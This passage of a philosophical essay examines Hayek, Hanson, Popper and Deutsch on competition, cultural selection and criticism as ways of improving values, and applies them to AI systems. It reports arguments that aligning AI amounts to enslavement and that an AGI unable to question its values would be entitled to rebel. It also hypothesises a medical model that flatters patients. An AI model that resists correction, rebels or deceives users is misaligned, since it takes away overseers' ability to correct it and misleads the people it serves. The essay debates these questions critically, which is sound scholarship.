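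Hayek falls back on comparing whole societies. He claims that societies that use competition discover more of the useful facts than those that don't, and that the history of civilisation confirms this "emphatically". Competition has to be compared with other methods that people could use, since no all-knowing planner is available. He adds that science is in the same position. Nobody can prove scientifically that its methods are the best, and people trust them because they have done better than the alternatives.

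Comparing societies gives decent evidence about competition in human economies. East and West Germany began with much the same people and traditions, and forty years later the West was far richer. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody can compare societies in which AI lineages with different values competed freely with societies in which they did not. We can only extrapolate from human markets, where the buyers were people and the firms had owners who were subject to the courts. Those features were nearly always present, so nobody knows how much of the markets' success depended on them.

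Some researchers have begun to put AI models into artificial markets, but those tests have the same limit as Smith's. Hayek also suggests that we should judge competition, like a scientific experiment, by the conditions under which it took place rather than by its results. This doesn't solve the problem either, because people learned which conditions make for a good experiment largely by seeing how earlier experiments turned out.

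### What counts as success

Hayek says that an economy, in the strict sense, is something like a firm, in which somebody uses the available means to serve a single ranking of ends. A market has no such ranking, so he calls it a "catallaxy" instead. He argues that because a market has no goal, one can't add up its output and measure how close it came to achieving one.

Hayek points out that it would be circular to measure the market's success by how well it meets demand. How strongly people demand things depends on their incomes, and the market has set those incomes.

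Hayek himself judges the market order by how much it improves the prospects of any person picked at random to pursue their own aims, whatever those are. He also says the best society is the one we would pick for our children if a lottery were going to assign their place in it. In his example, someone might find the life of the old landed aristocracy the most attractive there has ever been, but would probably choose an industrial society, because a child in the aristocratic society would be much more likely to end up as a farm labourer than an aristocrat.

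People's purposes therefore have two roles in the theory. They are the source of the price signals, since the price of tin moves because people want tin for something. They are also the standard for judging the signals, which are worth having only if they help people get what they want. In a passage from his 1973 essay "Liberalism", quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek recommends competition for finding "better ways for the pursuit of human aims", with the aims themselves coming from people.

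The signals, however, weight people by how much they can spend, while the standard gives everyone an equal chance of being picked at random. A millionaire who collects tin soldiers can move the price of tin more than a whole street of Ada's customers can, but is no more likely than any one of them to be picked.

Hayek thought this gap tolerable because general growth had done more than anything else to raise the incomes of the poorest over two centuries. He was also willing to use money from outside the market to support people who couldn't earn enough. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on how human economies have developed, and the theory of prices doesn't guarantee that spending power and human prospects will continue to correspond roughly.

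### Imitation under pressure

In Hayek's account, Ada copies Ben because she will lose her workshop if she doesn't, whereas one of Mill's onlookers would copy him because she had seen his way of working and thought it better. Hayek calls competition "a kind of impersonal coercion" and says it can change people's behaviour in ways that no instructions or commands could.

He wants the pressure to reach customs as well as techniques. In poor countries especially, he argues, habits will change only when the few who are ready to experiment can make it necessary for the others to imitate them. In the later book, Hayek describes competition as a method for "breeding certain types of mind", and says that people who stick to their old ways should have no protection against even an absolute decline in their position. (His theory that whole systems of rules evolve in a similar way is a separate argument.)

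Mill accepted much of this for trade. He held in *On Liberty* that society owes a beaten competitor no protection unless the winner used force or fraud. But he treated trade separately from personal conduct, and he wanted ways of living to spread by example.

The difference affects what we can learn from the fact that something has spread. If people copy an experiment they were free to ignore, that is some evidence that it looks good to them. Ada's copying is evidence about lantern buyers and the price of tin, but she and her workers may hate the new method.

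A practice can spread through a trade even when everyone in the trade would prefer that nobody followed it. Suppose one shop in a town starts opening on Sundays and takes customers from the rest. The others follow, and after a year each shopkeeper has roughly the same sales as before but no day off. Hayek would answer that the shopkeepers are also customers and gain from everybody else's longer hours and lower prices. This is often true, because the people who lose as sellers in one market are buyers in all the others.

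### Witt's objection

In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) objects that competition also produces innovations, and that nobody can predict what effects innovations will have. A working paper with the same title, Witt (2011), gives the argument in detail. It distinguishes situational knowledge, such as which lantern is cheaper to make at today's price of tin, from technological knowledge, meaning new products, materials and techniques. Hayek's lecture explicitly sets aside technological progress, and Witt thinks the discovery procedure looks so benign because of this omission.

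Innovations can ruin people who have put their money or training into whatever the new thing replaces. No private insurer covers this risk, since nobody knows what the next invention will be. Hayek tended to see demands for "social justice" as attempts by declining groups to protect their position. Witt suggests, more charitably, that cautious voters support welfare payments because they can't buy this insurance individually.

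The other harm is physical. Manufacturers welcomed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as cheap and convenient gases for refrigerators and spray cans. People learned only years later that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments can't tax or ban a harm that no one has thought of. This leaves liberals with a dilemma. Letting innovators go ahead may violate the rights of people who never agreed to the risk, but strictly protecting those people would mean prohibiting any really new material or technology. Witt argues that because Hayek is right about how little anyone knows, he can't settle the matter in advance. In practice voters settle it, according to how much risk they are willing to bear.

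Hayek's lecture overlooks the people whom innovation ruins, but he discusses them at some length in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* and has a good reply. He argues that their earlier income came from the same process that later ruined them, and that they have gained all along from thousands of similar changes elsewhere. A rule that disregards such losses is therefore likely to improve everyone's chances in the long run. He also accepted a guaranteed minimum for people who cannot earn a living in the market. IEA (2023), a paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, stresses that he did not advocate laissez-faire. On this half of the objection, he and Witt differ largely over how generous the safety net should be.

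On physical harm, a Hayekian can reply that regulators are as ignorant as inventors. Forbidding a new refrigerant also has unforeseen consequences, such as spoiled food. It may be wiser to let people try things, watch what happens and change the general rules when a harm appears. This is roughly what happened with CFCs. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

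But atmospheric scientists found the problem, and governments dealt with it by treaty. No price rose as the ozone thinned, because nobody owned the ozone layer or could charge for using it up. The reply is a sound defence of markets only in a society that also has scientists looking for hidden damage and governments able to act in time.

### If the buyers and sellers were AI systems

An AI agent that shops for a person changes little in principle. If the agent bids as she would have, the price of lanterns still reflects what a human wants. The situation is different if AI systems spend on their own behalf. In an economy with ninety-nine such systems for every human, all trading honestly, prices might respond to every shortage of tin within seconds and direct the metal to the highest bidder, but nearly all the bidders would be AI systems.

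Whether this would be a success depends on who is in Hayek's draw. A participant picked at random would be an AI system ninety-nine times out of a hundred. If the aims of AI systems count as much as ours, the arrangement could be very good even if humans did badly. If only human aims count, the market's signals no longer match the standard for judging it, and the market keeps getting better at serving participants whose aims don't count. Humans would also lose the shopkeeper's consolation, since people who could no longer sell much would have little to spend in anyone else's shop. Who belongs in the draw is a moral question that Hayek's theory can't settle, and it has to be answered before anyone can say how well the market is doing.

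Hayek's work offers one good reason to welcome AI systems with strange aims. He argues that most of the knowledge we rely on is a by-product of other people exploring in directions we would not have taken, because they wanted different things. An AI lineage devoted to moss might well discover something useful to people who have no interest in moss. The argument holds even if the lineage's aims aren't good, but only if it trades what it finds and respects other people's property.

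For the same reason, we can't use the argument to judge which aims are good. If the moss lineage grew rich, we would learn that it was skilled at supplying things others would pay for, but not whether moss is worth devoting a life to. Competition might well change what the other lineages wanted, as Hayek thought it changed what people want. But Irwin and Yuengert report that he considered it "probably unanswerable" whether people whose aims have changed along the way are better off, and that he said the answer did not matter. He could say so because his case for markets didn't depend on the answer, whereas anyone who hopes to find better values through competition needs one.

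## Selection among whole cultures, and Hanson's proposal for AI

Hayek's theory of markets assumes that people already respect property and keep their contracts. In his later work, he tried to explain where these habits came from. In 1979 he added an epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that stated the view of moral evolution he said had guided the whole work. He then built his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), around that view.

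Hayek's account begins with hunting bands of fifteen to forty people who defended a territory against outsiders. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek, he argues that nearly every later advance required people to break or repress some of the instincts suited to that life. For example, they had to learn to trade with strangers and to keep the profit while a neighbour went short. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, explains that such rules felt unnatural and that many people hated them. Some groups came to follow them anyway, often by accident and never because they had worked out the consequences, and those groups grew in numbers and wealth compared with their neighbours. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* adds that Hayek meant cultural evolution, not selection by war.

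Imagine two farming valleys. In Upper Valley, anyone whose harvest fails may take grain from a cousin. In Lower Valley, the priests teach that a god blinds anyone who opens another family's grain store. Lower Valley's rule is harsher, and the reason given for it is false. But families there store more grain because they expect to keep it, and merchants visit because their goods are safe. Two hundred years later, Lower Valley has five times as many people, and villages in Upper Valley have begun to adopt its customs and its belief in the god.

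Mill needed onlookers who could recognise a better way of living, and Hayek's markets need buyers who know what a lantern is worth to them. Lower Valley's rule can spread without anyone making such a judgement. The villagers who copy Lower Valley can see that it is prosperous, but they may not know which custom is responsible, and the rule could spread through births and deaths even if nobody copied anything. The rule is selected by survival rather than by anyone's evaluation of it. This is a large part of the theory's appeal for Hayek, who thought that no one could trace all the effects of a moral rule.

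### Why anyone keeps the rules

In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, Vanberg (1986) criticised the theory for explaining rules by their benefits to groups. Groups don't decide anything, so an explanation has to show why individuals would follow the rule.

Suppose twenty households in a village share an irrigation ditch. A day's digging takes a household 1 unit of effort and produces 3 units of extra crops, spread evenly over all twenty farms. If everyone digs, each household ends up 2 units better off. But a household that stays home saves 1 unit of effort and loses only 0.15 units of crops, its share of what its digging would have produced. Villages where everyone digs will outgrow villages where nobody does, but within each village the households that shirk do better than those that dig.

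Vanberg thought most biologists considered group selection rare in nature, and he concluded that Hayek should give it up. Hodgson (1991) examined this criticism in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution*. According to Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, Hodgson answered that the biologists Vanberg relied on trace selection down to genes, so their argument would rule out the individual organism as a unit of selection as well as the group. If selection can work on anything larger than a gene, there is no special reason to stop at individuals.

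That answers the point about biology, but not the problem of villagers who stay home while others dig. Whitman deals with this problem by distinguishing two filters. People must first accept a rule, because it seems plausible or useful or is simply easy to imitate. Only then can it affect how many people live and prosper under it. Villages that somehow got everyone digging, perhaps through gossip or fear of the god, would then do better than the others. Whitman agrees with Vanberg that Hayek neglected the first filter and wrote as though groups just "happened" to change their rules.

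This repair seems right, but it lets human judgement back into the theory, because a rule that people detest enough won't survive long enough to make their village rich. In a society of AI systems, the first filter on rules would be what those systems found plausible or attractive.

Vanberg also pointed out that a group can get stuck. Suppose every village in a district holds its market on Monday, though Thursday would suit them all better. No village gains by moving alone. Whitman accepts this and compares it to a species stuck on the lower of two fitness peaks. He adds that Hayek knew of such traps. Hayek described case law as "a sort of one-way street" and wanted legislatures to correct it when judges had taken it too far in one direction.

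### Whether survivors are good

Whitman shows that Hayek did not believe that whatever survives must be good, though many critics have accused him of it. One sociologist Whitman cites thought this belief would commit Hayek to accepting even Nazism. But Hayek wrote that the results of group selection are not "necessarily 'good'", any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted so long. As early as 1960, in a passage Caldwell quotes, he said there was no guarantee that a new state of society would satisfy people more than the old one.

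Evolution in biology doesn't produce perfect results either. According to Whitman, it would reliably find the best design only with unlimited time and an unchanging environment. In practice, traits such as the human appendix linger after they stop being useful, and Hayek thought our small-band morality does too. Useless or harmful traits can also spread alongside useful ones, as a false belief about a god spreads with secure grain stores. And good mutations often disappear by chance. So selection often fails to maximise even survival, and Whitman notes that there is still less reason to expect it to maximise anything else, except by coincidence.

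This clears Hayek of the charge, but it also means that we can't use his theory to judge which values are better. If some survivors are bad, we need a test other than survival to identify them. Whitman says that anyone who criticises rules from within the theory must approve of the standard by which selection works, and that Hayek seems to. *The Evolution of the Market* warns that anyone who explains the market by evolution and also wants to argue against interfering with it faces a serious problem. One critic quoted in *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) complained that the theory's best advice is to "wait and see".

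If many generations have lived under a rule, in good times and bad, it is probably at least not ruinous. We have no such evidence for a new rule, and AI systems have no traditions that old.

### Counting people

In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek says that the successful groups enjoyed a "comparative increase of population and wealth". For most of history, population grew with wealth because a richer village could feed more children, but the two no longer rise together in industrial societies.

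Whitman discusses the fall in European birth rates after industrialisation. If mothers had passed on the wish for a small family only to their own daughters, it should have died out, since those mothers had fewer daughters. It spread because women also learned it from one another. Better food and sanitation kept the population growing, so for a long time the groups that adopted it suffered no disadvantage. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* uses this kind of evidence against Hayek, arguing that market morality has maladaptive tendencies by his own test of which groups expand and reproduce.

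The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would number about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Judged by population growth alone, their morality is much fitter than that of the market societies around them. Hayek could fairly answer that they depend on those societies for peace, medicine and customers, so they haven't shown that their rules could support billions of people. But that answer relies on a standard other than growth.

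Population is an even worse measure for AI. Someone can copy a model in minutes, so one lineage might outnumber all the others just because it is cheap to run.

### Kitcher's moral codes

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also sees competition between groups but judges the results differently. In a 1994 passage that Whitman quotes, he wrote that natural selection may have done no more than give people the capacity for social arrangements and the ability to "formulate ethical rules". In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher applies Mill's phrase "experiments of living" to the moral codes of human groups, which he says have competed for tens of thousands of years.

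Kitcher thinks these codes began as a remedy for failures of altruism. Our ancestors lived in small bands and cared about one another, but not reliably. When sympathy failed, they quarrelled and then had to spend a lot of time making peace. Rules about sharing and violence made such failures less common. In his view, a moral code improves when it gets better at remedying these failures. A code can therefore win the competition without being an improvement, for example because its followers have better weapons.

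In comparing the two valleys, Kitcher would consider both that Lower Valley's rule reduced fights over grain and that a man whose crop failed might starve beside his cousin's full store. The fivefold growth in population wouldn't be enough to convince him that the rule was better.

Kitcher accepts the objection that morality has acquired other purposes since the Stone Age, and that these may conflict. When they do, he wants people to work out an answer in a discussion that includes everyone affected, with accurate information and a real effort to sympathise with each other. So his account does have an evaluator, which is this discussion, and its requirements are demanding.

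It is unclear how far his standard would apply to AI lineages. They might well need rules to stop them fighting. But a million copies of one model could avoid quarrels by all wanting exactly the same thing. This would not remedy any failure of altruism, because the copies need not care about anybody.

### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson shares Hayek's view that selection among groups shaped human morality, but he thinks the process has broken down. He gives his fullest account in an interview, Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Together with his blog posts, it yields an argument with five premises:

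1. Some norms have to be shared across a culture, and these improve only through selection among whole cultures.
2. Such selection works when there are many cultures, bad ones fail quickly, and neither the cultures nor their circumstances change too fast.
3. All these conditions have worsened over the past three centuries, so shared norms now drift.
4. AI systems will also get their norms from culture, and markets could select strongly among AI cultures.
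5. Laws that tie AI to human culture would prevent this.

He concludes that we should let capitalism run the world of AI and allow AI cultures to change.

A company illustrates the first premise. An employee who finds a better way to write a sales letter can use it, and colleagues can copy it. But the employee can't adopt a private version of the company's filing rules, which improve mainly when companies with better rules drive out companies with worse ones. Hanson puts norms about marriage, parenting and education in the same class as filing rules. As evidence that such selection matters, he says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones, and that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as rivers and coral reefs, than from large open ones. When Ivan asked how much more, Hanson said it was substantial but that he would have to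 check the papers.

For the third premise, he compares the world of 1700 with ours. He estimates that in 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Villagers lived close to starvation, so a village that adopted a disastrous custom soon disappeared. They tried to do things as their parents had, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double. Since then, nation states have merged the villages into a hundred or two hundred national cultures, and the world's elites are merging those into one. Rich and peaceful cultures rarely die. The economy now doubles in under twenty years, and young people set out to change their culture. Whitman had seen part of this problem in 1998, when he remarked that if the whole world counts as a single community, drift "could therefore be quite dramatic".

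Hanson regards falling fertility as the main symptom. Fewer people means less innovation, and in *Cultural Drift of Digital Minds* (Overcoming Bias) he estimates that we have a little over half a century's worth of progress left at past rates, unless human-level AI comes first. He grants that such AIs could replace the missing people, but asks whether their norms would drift too.

Hanson's counts are rough, but the world almost certainly has far fewer separate ways of life than it had in 1700. His inference from strong selection to good norms is more doubtful. Many of those peasant cultures kept serfdom and the subjection of women for centuries. Hanson says he values open inquiry most in our culture, and he lists democracy and gender equality among the things we might lose. All three spread widely during the period in which, on his account, selection was failing. He explains this by saying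 that the most successful societies were liberal and the rest were afraid of being left behind. That is still selection, but among a few dozen rich nations that could watch and argue with each other, which is much closer to Mill's picture than to selection among starving villages.

### Digital minds at subsistence wages

Hanson expects selection among digital minds to be severe. People or companies could make such minds much faster than the economy could grow, so, unless regulation prevented it, wages would quickly fall to subsistence. At that point, he writes in Overcoming Bias, digital minds could succumb to "poverty, disease, and war" as easily as our ancestors did. (A commenter wondered why a virtual world would have disease.)

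Suppose it costs £100 a month to run one copy, and its work brings in £1,000. People will make more copies until competition for work pushes earnings down to about £100 per copy. Then a culture whose members spend a tenth of their time on something unprofitable earns £90 per copy and can't cover its costs. Norms that pay for themselves, such as keeping promises to trading partners, would survive, but mourning the dead and curiosity about questions with no commercial use probably wouldn't.

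Hanson thinks the mechanism would work because of this harshness. If digital minds can suffer, it would also be a terrible way to live, and he would need to explain why the resulting norms would justify that suffering. When Ivan asked whether capitalism would preserve open inquiry, Hanson said he was "not that convinced" it would. He advised people to choose something they love and package it with traits that capitalism rewards. This is sensible, but it assumes that people already know what is worth saving, and at £100 a month there is little room for anything capitalism doesn't reward.

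He is also unsure whether the mechanism would be strong enough. In the interview he says AI would improve only one of his four parameters, the strength of selection, and that this "may not be enough". Digital minds might have no more variety than we do, and they would have to adapt to even faster change. Easier communication would push them towards a single culture, though he thinks the transition to AI might create some variety if different groups managed it differently.

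The fifth premise concerns how people might block the market, and Hanson describes two ways in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* on Overcoming Bias. If people love AIs too much, they may give AIs rights that protect them from capitalism, as laws now protect human workers. If people hate or fear AIs too much, they may force AIs to follow human culture. AI culture would then decline along with ours until, Hanson fears, the AIs revolted. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, he goes further and equates the total alignment that some people demand with eternal enslavement. His objection to enslaving AIs is in some tension with his hope that nobody protects them from starvation wages.

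For human culture, Hanson now thinks a different fix for drift is most promising, which is to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering", as he writes in a post on Overcoming Bias. One candidate is futarchy, his design for a government in which voters choose goals and betting markets forecast which policies would achieve them. Another is to use markets to estimate a group's future adaptive success, and to reward or dismiss its leaders as the estimate rises or falls. Both schemes bring back an evaluator and the question of who sets its standard.

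### Adaptive for what?

Hanson hopes for "more adaptive" AI cultures, but a commenter on Overcoming Bias objects that he uses the word in several senses. It can mean that a culture is good at spreading itself, that it helps its members have more children, or that an AI is good at earning money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. These can conflict, as they already do in rich countries, where capitalism spreads while birth rates fall. The commenter adds that building nuclear weapons can be adaptive for each nation while making a war that kills everyone more likely.

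Hanson could answer that extinction is the worst outcome and that only adaptive cultures avoid it. That is a reason to want some adaptiveness, but not a reason to prefer the AI culture that makes the most copies of itself to one that makes fewer and looks after people better, provided both can survive.

Another comment is signed M Raige, a byline for AI-collaborative writing directed by Mike Randolph. It argues that a market shapes its competitors without aiming at a particular result, as a river cuts a canyon, and that the competitors keep changing the conditions that select them. Over time, an AI lineage would be partly selecting itself. For instance, one that makes entertainment can change what its customers enjoy, and one that grows rich can pay for lobbying to change the law.

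Human firms do this too, through advertising and lobbying, and economies have improved people's lives anyway. But human customers still get hungry, cold and bored however much advertising they see, which limits how far firms can change them. If AI systems were the customers as well as the producers, as in the AI economy imagined earlier, that limit would largely disappear. Computing costs would still favour minds that are cheap to run, but hardly anything would keep the standard for a good product from changing.

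### Carlsmith on changing values

People who worry about AI often say that its values might be so alien that a future under its control would be worthless. Hanson replies that human values have changed enormously and that future humans would have values very unlike ours even without AI, so fearing AIs more than our own descendants would be mere partiality. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants the facts but argues that if human values would drift until the future was worthless from our point of view, that would give us a second problem without making the first any better. Anyone who cares how the future goes would then have reason to steer how both AI and human values develop.

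Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith agrees that we are, but thinks this is a poor test because nearly anyone is glad to have their own values rather than someone else's. If we created beings devoted to maximising suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values.

Whether the Greeks would be glad is more relevant. Aristotle defended slavery. If a good argument could have changed his mind, then preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values, so he can't easily use this argument. If the Greeks would still have been horrified after hearing all our reasons, this suggests that we too might be horrified by what comes next, even after reflection.

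Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later minds care about. He doesn't want to freeze today's opinions, and he would leave room for changes that we would endorse on reflection. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have humanlike values from the fact that developers train them for human jobs. Carlsmith's reply refutes the argument that drift among humans should make us more relaxed about drift among AIs, but it doesn't refute Hanson's diagnosis of drift.

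### A model of selection between groups

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model in which selection within groups and selection between groups favour different habits. The simulated people are either complement users, who ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, or substitute users, who let AI produce most of the result.

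In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. The most likely result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, and results vary around it with a spread of β. Most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few do better, and the next generation learns from them. In a group of *N* people who all use AI in the same way, average skill rises in proportion to

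β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α.

A wide spread speeds up progress because it produces more exceptional learners. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI makes copying more accurate but also makes results more alike, and that both effects are stronger when people use AI as a substitute.

In one comparison, complement use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use halves both. If α is 1 and β is 0.5 without AI, and everyone copies the same expert, substitute users average 0.36 below the expert, complement users 0.53 and people without AI 0.71. Substitute users look the most successful, so others imitate them. But by the formula, a group of 1,000 substitute users advances only half as fast as a group of 1,000 complement users, because it produces far fewer exceptional learners. In the simulation, the population that takes up substitute use leads at first, but the one that takes up complement use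 overtakes it after 18 generations.

When anyone can copy anyone else's habits, substitute use takes over. Zhong and colleagues then divided the population into three groups. In one run, where people had a 0.85 probability of meeting someone from their own group, complement use became dominant because the group where it began pulled ahead and the others copied it. But when the researchers varied that probability over 100 runs, complement use spread through the whole population only at values above about 0.9.

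The competing variants in the model are human habits of using AI. There is only one AI system, which has no values and never changes. The researchers measure success by a skill they assume is worth having. They acknowledge that neither their model nor the older model of cultural evolution it builds on has strong empirical validation. They still recommend diverse AI models and firm boundaries between organisations as a route to AI alignment, but their simulation doesn't test this.

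As an analogy, the model supports Hanson's view that habits which benefit a whole group need selection between groups. But it also suggests that an open market is unlikely to provide such selection. AI developers borrow freely from each other, and Hanson himself expects cheap communication to push digital minds towards a single culture. With so few barriers between groups, market pressure would act mostly on individual systems and favour whatever earned their owners the most money soonest, even if this eventually left every AI culture worse off.

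## Popper's open society and correction by criticism

In Hanson's account of the world of 1700, a village that adopted a disastrous custom starved, and the custom disappeared with it. Karl Popper thought people had found a less harmful way to get rid of bad ideas. In *All Life is Problem Solving*, Popper (1999) describes all learning as having three stages: a problem, several attempted solutions, and the elimination of those that fail. An amoeba tries one movement after another until one works. A species produces mutations, most of which kill the organisms that carry them. A scientist proposes theories and tests them.

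The amoeba and Einstein differ in the third stage. The amoeba's expectation is part of its body, so a wrong expectation can kill it. Einstein wrote his theory down, so he and everyone else could attack it without attacking him. In science, as Popper puts it, "we get our hypotheses to die for us". Language makes this possible. My thought that it will rain today is mixed up with my hopes and fears, but once I say it aloud, anyone can dispute it. Scientists can also arrange the harshest test they can think of, rather than wait for their theories to fail.

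Popper's favourite example is his friend John Eccles, a brain scientist who for nearly two decades defended the theory that nerve cells signal to each other electrically, while rivals thought a chemical carried the signal. Eccles learned from Popper that there was no disgrace in being refuted, and he stated his theory precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. In the 1950s, recordings that he and his colleagues made inside nerve cells did refute it. He then adopted the chemical theory and helped to develop it. Researchers later found that some nerve cells do signal electrically. Unlike an extinct species, the electrical theory could return for the cases it fitted, because criticism had eliminated neither Eccles nor the record of his theory.

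Popper's open society is one whose people can treat its beliefs, policies and rulers in the same way, criticising and replacing them without violence.

### Retired, retrained or argued out

Popper's contrast between natural selection and criticism gives different answers depending on whether we regard an AI model as a being that holds ideas or as an idea that people hold. Suppose a company discovers that its medical-advice model tells patients what they hope to hear, and retires the model and its whole lineage. For the lineage, this is natural selection, because everything else the model could do is lost along with the flattery. For the company, it is criticism if the engineers treated the model as a hypothesis, which means they said what they expected of it, tested it, and discarded it because they found that it misled patients. It is not criticism if they dropped the model only because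 a rival's sold better.

Retraining looks more like criticism because it removes the flattery while keeping most of the model. But ordinary retraining adjusts the weights until the unwanted answers become rare, rather than giving the model a reason to change them. It could remove a true belief about drug doses in much the same way. The engineers may have criticised the flattery among themselves, but they changed the model through something closer to conditioning.

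Someone could also argue with the model by describing patients who put off treatment because of false comfort, and let it answer. This would be criticism in the full sense, provided that a bad argument would not have changed the model's view. A model that drops its view whenever anybody objects hasn't learned anything from the objection. With present language models, any change usually lasts only as long as the conversation, because the weights stay the same. The next patient gets the same flattery unless the developer retrains the model or gives it a memory.

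Popper also sets a condition for the critic. In *Utopia and Violence*, he distinguishes argument from propaganda by the arguer's readiness to be convinced in turn. Engineers who debate with a model but will retrain it regardless of its answers are not having a discussion in his sense. They may have good reason to keep the final decision, since they can't yet tell whether the model's answers are sincere. But it would be misleading to report that they had persuaded it.

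### Removable rulers

In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He asks this instead of the question political philosophers have asked since Plato, which is who should rule. He defends elections because they let people dismiss a government, and he doesn't claim that majorities are usually right. He also defends them because a government that people can dismiss has a strong incentive to keep them content, as he had argued in Der Spiegel's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987).

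Popper's approach to policy is similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, aim at a definite evil such as unemployment, and adjust the reform as they saw its effects. If they remodel all of society at once, they can't tell which change caused which result. A health service that replaces only the AI model that books appointments can compare waiting times before and after, but if it replaces all its models on the same night and more patients then miss their scans, it will have a much harder time finding out why.

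Small steps are not always better. Britain's apprenticeship scheme for freed slaves was a cautious reform, and Antigua did well by skipping it. Popper could reply that he meant to limit how many things a reform changes, not how quickly it ends an evil. This seems fair, though ending slavery changed a great many things.

In the 1987 article, Popper says "it does not matter who rules" if people can remove the government peacefully. Taken literally, this would permit an AI government that its subjects could vote out, and would condemn a human government that AI systems kept in office against the voters' wishes.

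The people who live under an AI system's decisions would have to be able to judge and dismiss it, though they would not need to understand its weights. Popper quotes Pericles as saying that few people can originate a policy but all can judge it, and adds that having lived under a party's rule gives voters some qualification to judge it. The system could not be in charge of counting the votes. Voters would also need an alternative to it, since Popper warns that people keep a bad government when the opposition looks no better. If every ministry ran on one AI lineage and no official remembered how to do the work, voters could dismiss the minister, but the same AI lineage would still make the decisions.

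They would also need to know whom to blame. Popper disliked coalition governments because each party can blame its partners for what it was forced to accept. A government department and its AI supplier could easily blame each other in the same way.

Popper objects even to a benevolent dictator, because such a ruler would take away everyone else's responsibility, and this objection would apply to an AI that ruled well. He also denies that any majority may give up the power to dismiss its rulers, so on his view voters would have no right to give an AI permanent power, even if nearly all of them wanted to.

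AI systems can also criticise people. A good objection is useful whoever makes it, so a society that ignored objections from AI would be worse off. Whether AI systems should help to choose and remove governments is much less obvious, and depends on whether they are members of the society or part of its machinery.

### Deutsch's case that general AIs would be people

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation and is a follower of Popper, thinks some AI systems would be members of an open society. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking consists of guessing explanations and criticising the guesses, and that children learn even their first language this way. He holds that any thinking being, whatever it is made of, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so he calls all such beings people. He uses the term artificial general intelligence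 (AGI) only for programs that can do this. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he argues that AGI is possible because computers are universal.

For Deutsch, an AGI would not have a fixed goal, because objectives are "ideas like any others", which a thinker makes up, criticises and improves along the way. Engineers have improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to lines of play likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn chess, but it could also decide mid-game to go for the most interesting position, refuse to play, or invent another game.

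Deutsch concludes that it would be wrong to build an AGI that could not question its values, just as it would be wrong to raise a child who could not choose a path in life. Such an AGI would be entitled to rebel, and it would also think badly, because a mind restricted in this way copes poorly with unforeseen difficulties. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some humans are, and would have courts fine them. He thinks we will avoid a robot apocalypse by giving AGIs full human rights and raising them as members of an open society.

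He also opposes leaving the job to selection. He says that evolving AGIs from simpler programs in a virtual world would be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering along the way. No one knows how to stop such a population from settling into a static culture, either.

Deutsch thinks this happened to our ancestors. Their brains were capable of innovation, yet almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He infers that their cultures trained children to fear anything new so thoroughly that nobody wanted to improve on tradition. The inference is speculative, since small, scattered groups may instead have kept losing what they invented. But if he is right, this history counts against part of his own case, because people who could think anything failed to improve their values for most of humanity's existence. The ability to think generally therefore isn't enough.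 The improvement came from a recent tradition of criticism, which AGIs would have to adopt and want to keep.

### Whether argument can correct ends

Popper was more cautious about ends than Deutsch is. In *Utopia and Violence* he says there is no scientific way to choose between two ends, such as a life with violence and a life without it. Argument may help, but only with someone willing to listen. *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a guide to a later essay of his, explains that he considered standards as open to criticism as factual claims. The important difference, in his view, is that people create a standard, such as a set of traffic rules, by adopting it, but don't create a fact by adopting a hypothesis. He added that our likes and dislikes are facts, which we can judge by our standards.

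So the paperclip maker imagined earlier could judge its own liking for paperclips if it had a broader standard, but it would also have to care about the answer. Many people understand the argument for vegetarianism and still eat meat. The universality of computers suggests at most that an AGI could understand any argument we can, which leaves open which arguments it would act on.

The Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach* quotes Deutsch as saying that good has one advantage over evil: "the bad guys are wrong". The rest of his reply is a reconstruction. He would probably say that bad ends depend on false beliefs, and that anyone who acts on those beliefs runs into problems that can't be solved without giving them up. Slavery's defenders did depend on a false belief about idleness, which failed when people tested it. He would probably add that a mind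 unable to question its goal of making paperclips would not be an AGI, and that freer minds would outwit it.

The reply is weaker for a mind that can question its one overriding aim but never sees a reason to. Nobody would have crippled its creativity, and it could be as inventive as Deutsch wants about everything except that aim.

### Criticism between unequals

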